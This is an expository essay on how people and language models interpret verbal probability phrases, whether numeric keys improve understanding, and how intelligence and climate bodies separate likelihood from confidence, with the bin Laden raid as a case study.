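Phrases for the same probability can imply opposite advice because they draw attention to different outcomes. "A small chance of a leak" draws attention to the leak happening, while "a leak is unlikely" draws attention to it not happening. Collins and Mandel tested this directionality with 258 people, who imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's shares. One group read that the stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, and another that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. Two more groups read "likely" or "about a 70% chance". Collins and Mandel had matched each word to its number using reviews of earlier studies, including Mosteller and Youtz's.

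The participants then imagined acting on the forecast, staying out of the stock after a low probability and buying it after a high one. They learned what happened to the price and rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser in future. When the stock rose despite a low forecast, they rated the adviser who had said "20%" more favourably than the one who had said "unlikely", by nearly one standard deviation. When the stock fell, they rated the adviser who had said "unlikely" more favourably, by 0.8 standard deviations. For high forecasts, using a word or a number made no clear difference to the ratings.

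Directionality explains this pattern well. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets the credit if the advice was right and the blame if it was wrong. "A 20% chance" mentions the stock rising and gives less clear advice. At high probabilities, the word and the number both suggest buying. In a second experiment, words conveyed the implied advice more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly.

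Neither result shows how often people would actually check a report, and the investment was imaginary. Still, the implied advice can be wrong for a particular reader, because the writer may not know how much effort a check would take or how much damage a leak would do. Collins and Mandel recommend giving the forecast as a number and making a separate, reasoned argument for any advice.

### Language models as readers

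Studies from 2024 gave mixed evidence on whether language models, which learn these words from human writing, read them as people do. Belem and colleagues gave ten models the same kind of sentences about Maria and her boss, and seven of the models matched the human group's most typical answers better than individual people did. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found more disagreement. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4 differed significantly from those of the Illinois respondents on 12 of 17 phrases. The medians were the same for "almost certain" but 15 points apart for "likely". GPT-4's reading of "we doubt" also differed by 40 points between English and Chinese.

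In August 2026 Petridis and colleagues published a test of 19 models, including several much newer ones, on eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain". Each model saw one expression at a time, without a sentence around it, and gave the probability as a whole number from 0 to 100. Every question was repeated ten times. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do, and almost all the models agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap between models and people was at "possible", where the models averaged about 51 and people about 37. The models also differed most from each other on this word.

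The models gave somewhat higher numbers than people did for most of the other words. Adding the numbers for opposite words gives an idea of how much higher they were.

| Pair of opposites | Sum for people | Sum for models |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and unlikely | 85 | 96 |
| Probable and improbable | 84 | 91 |
| Very likely and very unlikely | 93 | 96 |

The numbers that models attach to "likely" and "unlikely" are on average between five and six points higher than people's. Models' numbers for opposite words also come closer to adding up to 100%, so Mosteller and Youtz's halving rule describes models less well than people.

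The evidence that the models overrate negative words more than positive ones is weak, although the paper's abstract singles out negative words for an upward bias. The models rated both kinds too high, and the extra increase for negative words averaged 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9. If there were no real difference, chance would produce an average this large about one time in twenty. When the models also had to explain their answers, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive. The human benchmark also dates from 1990, so people's use of the words may have changed since.

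Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but increased the differences between models. It also occasionally caused large errors. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

A model could match people's averages and still use the words inconsistently, so the researchers also ran a round-trip test. They picked a random number from 0 to 100 and asked a model for a phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number that phrase meant. If the original number was 43 and the model answered 50, the error was 7.

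A model that always ended at 50, whatever the starting number, would have an average error of 25. A model that gives only *k* different numbers has an average error of at least 25/*k*, because even if those numbers are evenly spaced, each covers a stretch of the scale 100/*k* wide, and a random point in that stretch is on average a quarter of its width from the middle. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave 15 different numbers, so its minimum was 1.7, and its actual error was 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 6.6. Four smaller models did worse than always answering 50, including Meta's Llama 3 8B with an error of 27.7. A reviewer therefore needs to know which model wrote a report, because "unlikely" from a small, cheap model may carry almost no information about the number behind it.

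### When the model disagrees with the author

In a real report, probability words are attached to a claim that a model may have learned is true or false. Belem and colleagues also tested their ten models on the true and false statements, again asking only what the speaker believed. In the six models that had matched people best, the average reading was 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. With 400 further statements, nine of the ten models showed gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

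The effect could also change the wording of a summary. The researchers gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, in which scientists considered a claim "probable". When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT's headline used the word "conclude". When the claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, its headline mentioned only a "possible link". The second headline misreports what the scientists in the passage believed, though a reader may prefer it. A reviewer who asks a model to summarise a report could get a mixture of the author's judgement and the model's.

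These results are for models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The August 2026 test cannot show whether they do, because it used the words without any statement attached.

### Language models as writers

The opposite task is to put a known risk into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) gave nine models sets of a hundred risk estimates for events such as floods, cancer and allergic reactions. The models had to choose one of the seven phrases on the IPCC's main scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A score between 0 and 1 measured whether a model used stronger phrases for higher probabilities, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and the next best model scored 0.78. Most of the others were small, so their poor results are weak evidence about other leading systems. The stakes of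 the event had no consistent effect on the choice of words.

The researchers also compared the models' choices with published ranges for the phrases. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, although GPT-5.4 did so by only about one percentage point on average.

Petridis and colleagues warn that when a model writes "unlikely", people will underestimate the model's probability, because models attach a higher number to the word than people do. That follows only if a model writes a word for the same probabilities it assigns when reading it. But the July study examined how models choose words and found an error in the other direction, with phrases that were too strong for the numbers. The two studies used different phrases, different human standards and mostly different models, so the direction of the error remains uncertain. A reviewer who depends on one system could give it a few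 dozen known probabilities and see which words it chooses.

The nine models also had to describe how uncertain each set of estimates was, in seven steps from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". None scored above 0.40, even with the summary statistics supplied, and most used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". But the task was harder than it looks from the scores, because all the sets were fairly narrow. For probabilities near 50%, the standard deviation ranged from about 7 percentage points in the widest sets to under 2 in the narrowest, and "somewhat certain" could reasonably describe either. When the researchers scored the answers against the variance of the estimates instead of their original measure of concentration, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57. None of the four official scales of likelihood ties "somewhat certain" to a particular spread, so a reader would know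 no better than the model what the phrase should mean.

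## Whether a printed key or a number corrects the reading

An official yardstick helps only readers who adopt its ranges. Psychologists have tested whether readers do so by showing people sentences from real reports and asking what probability the writers meant.

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports such a test with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, including one that called it "very likely" that heat waves would become more frequent. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors might mean. One group had no key. A second group saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it at any time.

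The table made little difference. About 6% of the ranges people gave for the four main phrases lay entirely within the official ones without it, and about 14% did with it. This is a strict test, because someone who takes "very likely" to mean 85% to 99% fails it. But many best estimates were also far off. A quarter of the participants put "very likely" below 70%, although the IPCC defines it as more than 90%.

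Two more groups read the same sentences with a numerical range next to each phrase, which worked better than the table. Even when the official range was printed in the sentence, 41% of best estimates fell outside it, compared with 53% in the groups without printed numbers. The median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still above the official maximum of 10%.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, only a small minority read "very likely" as the IPCC intended, and the vast majority took it to mean around 70%. Printing the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. Language or culture may also matter. *Lost in translation*, a comparison of the British and Chinese public, found that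 Chinese readings were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more than British ones.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that the table had so little effect in the international study because participants had only a link to it, which they clicked about one time in eight. The wording of the ranges may also have confused people. The table gave "likely" as "above 66%" and "very likely" as "above 90%", which left it unclear whether "likely" stopped at 90%. In an earlier experiment, people's readings were less drawn towards 50% when the key gave both ends of a range, such as "0–33%" instead of "below 33%".

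### Four ways of showing the key

Wintle and colleagues tested several ways of showing readers the US scale, whose ranges barely overlap. They randomly assigned 924 participants, more than half of them from Australia, to one of four formats. Participants read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". As in the climate studies, they gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the writer meant.

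| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase alone | 32% | 59% |
| The phrase and a link that opened the full table | 39% | 64% |
| The phrase, with its range appearing under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| The phrase with its range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap score is the length of the range shared by the reader's answer and the official definition, divided by the distance from the lower of the two minimums to the higher of the two maximums. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5% to 20%. If a reader answers 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 points (5% to 15%) and together span 19 (1% to 20%), so the score is 10/19, or about 53%. If the ranges don't meet, the score is negative, and it falls further as the gap between them widens.

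Many participants never looked at the key unless it was in the sentence. Only 47% of those with the link ever opened the table, and on average they opened it for two of the eight sentences. In the mouse-pointer group, 46% said they used the feature, on average for four or five sentences. Among people who used the key at least once, the overlap was 44% with the link and 49% with the pointer, still well below the 66% for brackets. It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from the key, because those who looked it up may have been more careful readers anyway, and most of them didn't look it up every time.

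A range in brackets could change what a reviewer does with the log-file report. Without a key, many people would take a phrase like "highly unlikely" as a reason to skip the check, but "very unlikely (5–20%)" shows them that the check is needed.

### Is the overlap score fair?

Mandel and Irwin objected that this score penalizes readers for being more precise than the key. NATO's "even chance" means 40% to 60%. A reader who takes it to mean 45% to 55% has understood it, but scores 50%. They preferred to measure how much of the reader's range lies inside the official range, which gives this reader 100%. The reader who answered 1% to 15% for "very unlikely" would score 10/14, or 71%, instead of 53%.

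When Mandel and Irwin rescored the data from Wintle and colleagues in this way, agreement rose, but the effect of the format remained. Their measure also has a weakness, because it gives a perfect score to a reader who thinks "very unlikely" can only mean 6% or 7%, and who would therefore misunderstand an author who used the phrase for an 18% chance. But brackets also put many more best estimates inside the official range, so the result doesn't depend on the formula.

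### Words, numbers or both

If a number in the sentence leads readers to the intended meaning, the writer may not need the probability word at all. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants saw NATO's five-term scale, then read an analyst's forecast that half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or, in another version, die). The forecast gave the probability as a word (such as "likely"), a range (such as "60% – 90%") or both. Participants could look at the scale again before answering, but not while they answered.

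| Format of the forecast | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Average share of the reader's range inside NATO's range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 40% |
| Word and range | 69% | 72% |
| Range only | 69% | 75% |

Participants did much better with a word and its range than with the word alone, but including the word made no measurable difference when the range was given. With words alone, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%, although participants had just seen the scale.

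Part of the reason is that 23% of the people who saw only a word answered exactly 50%, compared with 5.5% of those who saw both and 2.6% of those who saw only the range. Some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. About 11% of the word-only group gave 50%, or very nearly, with no margin on either side. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people could not turn the word into a number, even though they did no worse than others on a test of numerical skill. The phrase "half of these civilians" may also have suggested 50%. It cannot have been enough by itself, since the other groups read the same phrase and rarely gave that answer, but it could have influenced readers who had no other number to go by.

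The percentages in the key helped readers little when the forecast contained only a word. Some participants in the word-only group had seen a version of NATO's scale that listed the five terms in order without numbers. Their best estimates were not significantly worse than those of people who had seen the full scale, though their ranges agreed with NATO's somewhat less (33% against 40%). People who went back to the full scale before answering did better than those who didn't, but still worse than people who had numbers in the forecast.

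Mandel and Irwin conclude that organisations should communicate probabilities in numbers and drop the official phrases. They also warn that when a range in brackets follows a word to define it, a reader may think the range describes the author's uncertainty about this particular case. Suppose an analyst has good reasons to put the chance of a leak at 22%. On the US scale, this is "unlikely (20–45%)", and a reviewer could easily conclude that the analyst thinks the chance could be as high as 45%.

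Budescu, Broomell and Por had suggested a less drastic solution, keeping the word but narrowing the range to fit the case. One finding might be "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)". In their experiment, some participants saw the IPCC's full ranges in the text and others saw ranges only 5 or 10 points wide. Those who saw the narrower ranges typically gave a range 11 points wide for "very likely", against 23 for those who saw the full ranges, so readers notice the extra precision. Budescu (2016) later made a similar proposal to the IPCC. The analyst in the example could write "unlikely (20–25%)", which removes most of the danger.

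Researchers still disagree about whether to keep the word alongside the number. Budescu, Broomell and Por wanted to serve readers who prefer either form. But Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 study of the risks of a cancer treatment, which tested the kind of word often used in patients' leaflets, such as "common". People who read the word together with "up to 1 in 10" overestimated the risk much more than people who read only the number. Words can also imply advice that the author did not intend. There is a good case for always including a number but a weaker one for always leaving out the word, since the word did no measurable harm in Mandel and Irwin's own experiment.

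Numbers have limits too. About three in ten participants who saw only a range gave a best estimate outside it. A single figure such as "90%" can mean exactly, at least, at most or roughly 90%. A probability is also unclear when the event it describes is vague. Budescu, Broomell and Por found that people assigned higher numbers to "likely" in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. They thought the vagueness of the first event might be one reason.

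### Fitting the ranges to the readers

An organisation could choose ranges that match what readers already take probability words to mean, instead of teaching them the official ranges. Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing such ranges in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015).

The simpler method uses peak values, the single numbers that people think fit each phrase best. Suppose that 30 of 100 readers choose 10% as the best number for "very unlikely" and 8 choose it for "unlikely", while 9 choose 20% for "very unlikely" and 25 choose it for "unlikely". The boundary between the phrases belongs between 10% and 20%, at the value that equal numbers of readers choose for each phrase.

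The other method also uses the lowest and highest numbers that each reader would accept. A membership function describes how well every probability fits a phrase, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Ho and colleagues gave each reader's best number a membership of 1 and the reader's lowest and highest numbers a membership of 0, and joined the points with straight lines. If the three numbers are *L*, *B* and *U*, the membership of a probability *x* is

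(x − L)/(B − L) between *L* and *B*, and (U − x)/(U − B) between *B* and *U*.

In an invented example, Anna takes "very unlikely" to mean 0% to 35% (best number 15%) and "unlikely" to mean 15% to 50% (best number 35%). Ben takes "very unlikely" to mean 0% to 25% (best number 5%) and "unlikely" to mean 5% to 40% (best number 25%). The membership of a 20% chance in "very unlikely", meaning how well it fits the phrase on a scale from 0 to 1, is (35 − 20)/(35 − 15) = 0.75 for Anna and (25 − 20)/(25 − 5) = 0.25 for Ben. Their average membership is 0.5.

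| Probability | "Very unlikely": Anna, Ben, average | "Unlikely": Anna, Ben, average |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.00, 0.50, **0.75** | 0.00, 0.50, **0.25** |
| 20% | 0.75, 0.25, **0.50** | 0.25, 0.75, **0.50** |
| 25% | 0.50, 0.00, **0.25** | 0.50, 1.00, **0.75** |

"Very unlikely" has the higher average below 20% and "unlikely" does above it, so the boundary is 20%. Anna alone would have put it at 25% and Ben at 15%.

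Ho and colleagues applied both methods to the answers of about 340 Americans from the international climate study.

| Phrase | IPCC | Peak values | Membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

They then checked the ranges against the answers of British and Australian participants. Among the British, 27% of best estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges, 44% inside the peak-value ranges and 50% inside the membership ranges. The Australian figures were 25%, 41% and 45%. (The article's text gives somewhat lower averages for the two new scales than its table does, but they are still well above the IPCC's.)

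This is a real improvement, but more answers will fall within wide ranges. The IPCC's "very likely" covers 10 points of the scale, while the new versions cover 25 and 35. The new scales also let an author call something "likely" when it will probably not happen. A code change with a 45% chance of being safe would be "likely" to be safe, which no reviewer should accept. One reason is that the four phrases had to cover the whole scale, with no phrase for chances around 50%.

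The second test used eight phrases from American and British intelligence. Ho and colleagues drew up the ranges from the judgements of 34 Canadian analysts and checked them against those of 27 British analysts. On average, the British analysts' judgements fell inside the membership ranges 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the peak-value ranges, 56% for the scale that British defence intelligence used at the time, and 53% for the US scale.

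But most of the new scales' advantage over the US scale came from the US scale's two extreme phrases. None of the British judgements of "remote chance" fell inside the US range of 1–5%, and only 12% of those for "almost certain" fell inside 95–99%. The question format may explain much of this. The Canadian analysts rated only multiples of ten, and neither range contains one. If the British analysts, who did a similar task, had the same choices, they could hardly have agreed with the US scale on these phrases. When the comparison left out the extreme phrases, the US scale scored 81% and the two new scales scored 78% and 79%.

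Wintle and colleagues also asked 809 people what the seven US phrases meant to them without a surrounding sentence, and let them answer with any number. The answers matched the official ranges reasonably well overall, but on average people put "almost no chance" too high and "almost certainly" too low. Adjusting the scale to fit these readers would make it useless for separating a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

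### Do numbers change decisions?

Agreement with a standard matters only if it affects what people do. Some intelligence officials have argued that numbers would lead to worse decisions, because "65%" looks more rigorous than "likely" and could encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2016), in *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words*, tested this argument on 407 national security officials, mostly senior military officers, and on members of the public recruited online.

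In the main version of the first experiment, 208 officials and 1,458 members of the public read about a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike in Yemen and support for local forces in Afghanistan. Some saw the chances in words and others in percentages, with "even chance" given as 50%, "likely" as 65% and "very likely" as 80%. They rated their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale. Another 199 officials read only the hostage case.

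Numbers made people more cautious than words did. In the group of 199 officials, average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The public also supported action less when they read numbers. The group of 208 officials did too, but the difference was not statistically significant. Numbers had no consistent effect on how confident people felt in their judgement.

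These results are evidence against the fear that numbers make people reckless, but they don't show that numbers lead to better decisions, because, as Friedman and colleagues note, acting on incomplete information is sometimes right. Part of the effect may also come from how the words were matched to numbers. In the surveys of ordinary readers, "likely" means about 70% and "very likely" about 85%, so those who read words may have imagined better odds than those who read "65%" or "80%". In that case the numbers corrected a misreading, but matching the words to different numbers would have changed the effect.

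### Writing numbers takes practice

In the second experiment, officials and 1,561 members of the public gave their own probability judgments on 40 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer every question with either a percentage or one of seven phrases. To compare the two formats fairly, they sorted the percentages into the same seven groups as the phrases and gave every answer in a group the same number. They then calculated Brier scores.

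People who wrote numbers did worse than people who used words. Their average scores were 13% higher among the officials and 11% higher among the public, mainly because of overconfidence, especially among the people who were least accurate anyway. Overconfidence could produce a gap of that size. Someone who is right four times out of five has an expected Brier score of 0.160 if they say "80%" and 0.183, about 14% higher, if they say "95%".

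The size of the gap depends on what numbers the phrases stand for. When Friedman and colleagues used Mosteller and Youtz's averages instead, it shrank to 9% for the officials and 5% for the public. With the ranges of the current US scale, it was 6% and 4%. Words still did better each time, so an organisation that starts asking for percentages should expect some of them to be too extreme at first. But the experiment was a single survey, so it can't show how people do after months of comparing their numbers with what happened. Numbers make such feedback easier to give, and Friedman and colleagues cite forecasting research in which it often improved performance substantially.

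Teaching people a fixed scale may not be enough to make them use its words consistently. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who are trained to link particular phrases to numbers. When the context changed, the forecasters' readings varied as much as other people's. Putting numbers in the reports themselves looks more promising. Alan Barnes, who managed a Canadian intelligence unit, had his analysts put numbers next to their phrases from 2004 to 2011, so a report might call a war "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, partly because percentages might look like the result of a scientific calculation. According to Barnes, they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgements. His account shows that analysts can work this way for years, though it is not a controlled experiment.

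Numbers also help when a reviewer has to combine several estimates. If a leak requires two independent faults, each with a 20% chance, the chance of a leak is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which is just low enough to skip the check in the log-file example. If each fault is only described as "unlikely", the reviewer has nothing to multiply. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2021 experiment that asked people to average and multiply probabilities. People with better numerical skills gave more accurate answers when the probabilities were numbers, but not when they were words. Participants also gave the same words different numbers within a short time, even though the context had not changed.

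## Likelihood and confidence as two separate ratings

Even an exact percentage doesn't show how sound its basis is, so several official bodies ask authors to rate their analytic confidence separately. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* applies a similar distinction to communication in general, separating direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the evidence for it.

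### Three official schemes

British intelligence analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The UK government gives them an evaluation tool with three categories: "information base" (the information and sources), "analytical rigour" (how the analysts examined that information), and "complexity and volatility" (the effect of the subject itself, such as how quickly a situation is changing).

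A low confidence rating can therefore have different causes. In the log-file example, if the system lacks a configuration file, the reviewer should find it. If the system only skimmed the code, the reviewer should rerun the analysis. If other programmers are rewriting the billing program every day, the reviewer should look again next week. Since the word "low" fits all three cases, British analysts add a statement that names the source of the remaining uncertainty, describes its effect and, where appropriate, explains how to increase confidence.

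In its directive ICD 203, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) asks analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their "confidence in the basis for this judgment". That confidence may depend on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. Reports that use a confidence level "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in the same sentence. An analyst has to write that an attack is likely and then rate the basis for that judgement in a separate sentence, rather than write "We have high confidence that an attack is likely".

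Even the rule blurs the distinction a little, because it refers to confidence "in an assessment or judgment" rather than in the basis for it. Confidence in a judgement sounds very much like a belief that the judgement is true, which the likelihood already expresses.

Under the IPCC's guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Only the IPCC's scheme has a separate scale for agreement, and only the British one has a separate category for volatility, so "high confidence" means something slightly different in each.

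### How "confidence" came to mean several things

A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, later released by ODNI (2024), traces the confusion to the 1950s. In 1953 American analysts wanted to attach degrees of confidence to figures for Soviet economic production, much as statisticians use margins of error. When the Defense Intelligence Agency tried out percentages in 1976, it also used letters to show the analyst's confidence in the source material. But in 1984 a committee used "confidence" to mean likelihood when it drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that matched likelihood phrases to ranges of probability.

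In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate judged with "high confidence", a term it did not explain, that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that the phrase could have meant a 90% chance, or a chance of about 60% together with a belief among most analysts that the judgement was probably correct. These two meanings have very different implications for a decision to invade.

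Congress responded to the Iraq estimate and the attacks of September 2001 with a law that required reports to express "uncertainties or confidence". The first version of ICD 203, in 2007, required a level of confidence but did not define it. Most agencies used three levels but did not agree on the criteria. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. According to the university's paper, most reports appear to default to "moderate".

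Senior readers complained, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to put probability and confidence in separate statements. ODNI made this a general rule in 2015. The confusion continued. Separate sentences stop a reader from running the two ratings together, but they don't help a reader who doesn't know what "moderate confidence" measures. The university's authors asked their readers whether the agencies should reinforce the existing guidance, refine the levels, replace them or do nothing. They suspected that the concept itself was the problem and that better guidance alone would not fix it.

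### The bin Laden estimates

In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. At a meeting in March, the head of the CIA team hunting for bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people seemed to be at about 80%, though some were as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that the discussion had left him more confused and that the probabilities "disguised uncertainty". He concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, use the episode to show how easily people confuse likelihood with confidence.

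The gap between 30% and 95% largely reflected the advisers' past experience and instructions rather than how poor the evidence was, since they had probably all seen much the same evidence. Morell attributed his lower figure to his experience with Iraq, which had made him wary of circumstantial evidence, while the counterterrorism officials had recent successes behind them. The lowest estimate came from a "red team", whose job was to question the evidence. Nobody gave the president a separate account of how good the evidence was or whether it would improve. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, even called the estimates percentages of confidence.

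If Obama had given equal weight to estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, he would have arrived at 69%. There was reason to adjust this up, because the red team was deliberately sceptical, and reason to adjust it down, because the team leader may have been too attached to the team's own work. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that Obama leaned towards caution, or that he defaulted to fifty-fifty, as people often do with complicated questions.

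Averaging makes sense only if the advisers share their evidence. Suppose two analysts both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns of secret arms imports and goes up to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40%. The average is 35%, but each analyst is missing the other's evidence. If the two clues are independent, both when an attack is coming and when it isn't, we can multiply the starting odds of 1 to 19 by about 8.1 for the imports and about 12.7 for the exercises. That gives odds of about 5.4 to 1, or a probability of about 84%. A decision-maker who sees only "30%" and "40%" can't work this out.

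### Is a single probability enough?

A serious objection to confidence ratings is that, as Friedman and Zeckhauser argue, a range of probabilities always comes down to a single number for someone who has to act now. Suppose two urns look the same, but one holds 40 red marbles in a hundred and the other holds 80. A person who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting a red one, the same as with a single urn that holds 60. Likewise, "between 50% and 70%" and "between 20% and 100%" both amount to 60% if nothing makes one part of the range more credible than another.

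The same applies to the log-file report. If the chance of a leak is somewhere between 2% and 10%, and no value in that range is more likely than another, the reviewer should treat it as 6%. That is above the 5% at which a check becomes worthwhile, so the reviewer should check, just as they would with a firm estimate of 6%.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that many people prefer to bet on an urn with exactly 50 red and 50 black marbles rather than on one with an unknown mixture. Some will pay extra for the known urn whether they are betting on red or black. This would make sense only if both colours had less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible.

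Some decision theorists think confidence does have a role here. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* represents the IPCC's confidence ratings as nested sets of probabilities and refers to several decision models that can use such ratings. For example, an analyst might have moderate confidence that the chance of a leak is 2–4% and high confidence that it is 1–10%. One possible rule would use the narrow range when the stakes are low and the wide one when they are high.

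But even someone who rejects such models can use confidence ratings, because the objection applies only to choosing between actions now. Decision-makers can often wait and learn more, and then they need to know how much the estimate might change, which Friedman and Zeckhauser call its responsiveness. They imagine three reports that Obama could have received in April 2011. Each gives a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound, but they differ in how much that estimate might change over the following month.

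To see what the difference is worth, suppose, using invented values, that a raid gains 45 points if bin Laden is there and loses 55 if he isn't. A raid is then worthwhile if the probability that he is there is above 55%. At 70%, raiding immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 45 − 0.3 × 55 = 15 points.

| What the estimate may be in a month | Expected value of waiting, then deciding | Gain from waiting |
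|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 15 | 0 |
| 0% (5% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 80% (75% chance) | 18.75 | 3.75 |
| 0% (15% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 100% (35% chance) | 23.25 | 8.25 |

In the first case the president would order the raid whatever he learned, so he would have no reason to wait. In the other cases he might learn something that made him call it off. Waiting is worthwhile if the benefit of learning more outweighs the drawbacks of delay, and here the main drawback was the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance and leave.

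The possible future estimates in every row have to average 70%, because an analyst who expects the estimate to go up should already have raised it. Working through the possible changes therefore also checks the analyst's consistency.

Checking a report is a way for a reviewer to gather more information. In the log-file example, the hour-long check always shows whether there is a leak, so the probability of a leak is enough to decide whether to do it. Confidence matters when a check is partial and would reveal more about some reports than others.

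### Three meanings of confidence

In 2013 Friedman and Zeckhauser thought analysts should use confidence ratings only to convey responsiveness. In their later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, they add two other meanings and argue that each matters to a different part of a decision.

The reliability of the available evidence is how much a judgement rests on evidence about the case itself rather than on what the analyst already believed. A doctor may tell a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a disease just because it is rare. After many tests, the doctor might give her the same probability, but with much better evidence. Standard decision theory treats the two estimates alike when the choice is between acting and not acting. Many people still think it wrong to harm someone without evidence about that person, which is why courts restrict hearsay and why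 police profiling is controversial. Reliability therefore mainly affects whether a decision is ethical and whether its makers can defend it in public.

The range of reasonable opinion is how far apart informed people's estimates could plausibly be. It doesn't always narrow as evidence improves. Climate scientists base their estimates on detailed simulations that leave little room for prior beliefs, but different models and data sets can still give substantially different answers. Disagreement can affect the legitimacy of a decision. For example, most American criminal trials require a unanimous jury to convict. Before the Iraq war, the State Department disputed the claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, and many observers think the government should not have acted on that claim without conclusively answering the objection. Disagreement can also lead to useful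 questions. Obama learned about Morell's experience with Iraq by asking why the estimates differed.

How much new information would change an estimate depends on the time and resources available, and the change can be small even when the evidence is poor. For example, an estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 is largely speculation, and reasonable people will disagree about it. But another month of study is unlikely to change the estimate much, so it deserves high confidence in this one sense.

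The bin Laden case shows the effect on timing. When officials first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to find other ways to gather information. By spring they had run out of practical ones. The evidence was still circumstantial and the advisers still disagreed, but they had little to gain from waiting.

In 2007 President Bush faced a similar choice about al-Kibar, a site in Syria where intelligence agencies had found a nuclear reactor. Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, had no doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but his analysts could not find its other parts, so he gave Bush that judgement with "low confidence". Bush replied that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, and decided not to attack. Friedman and Zeckhauser use the case to show that reliability matters separately from probability. It is an imperfect test, because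 the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so the threat was not imminent in any case and waiting would do little harm.

The university's paper on confidence levels rejects Hayden's combination of near certainty and low confidence. It gives an invented example in which "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is followed by "We have low confidence in this judgment", and calls the pairing "nonsensical". Whether the pairing is nonsensical depends on what the analyst means by confidence.

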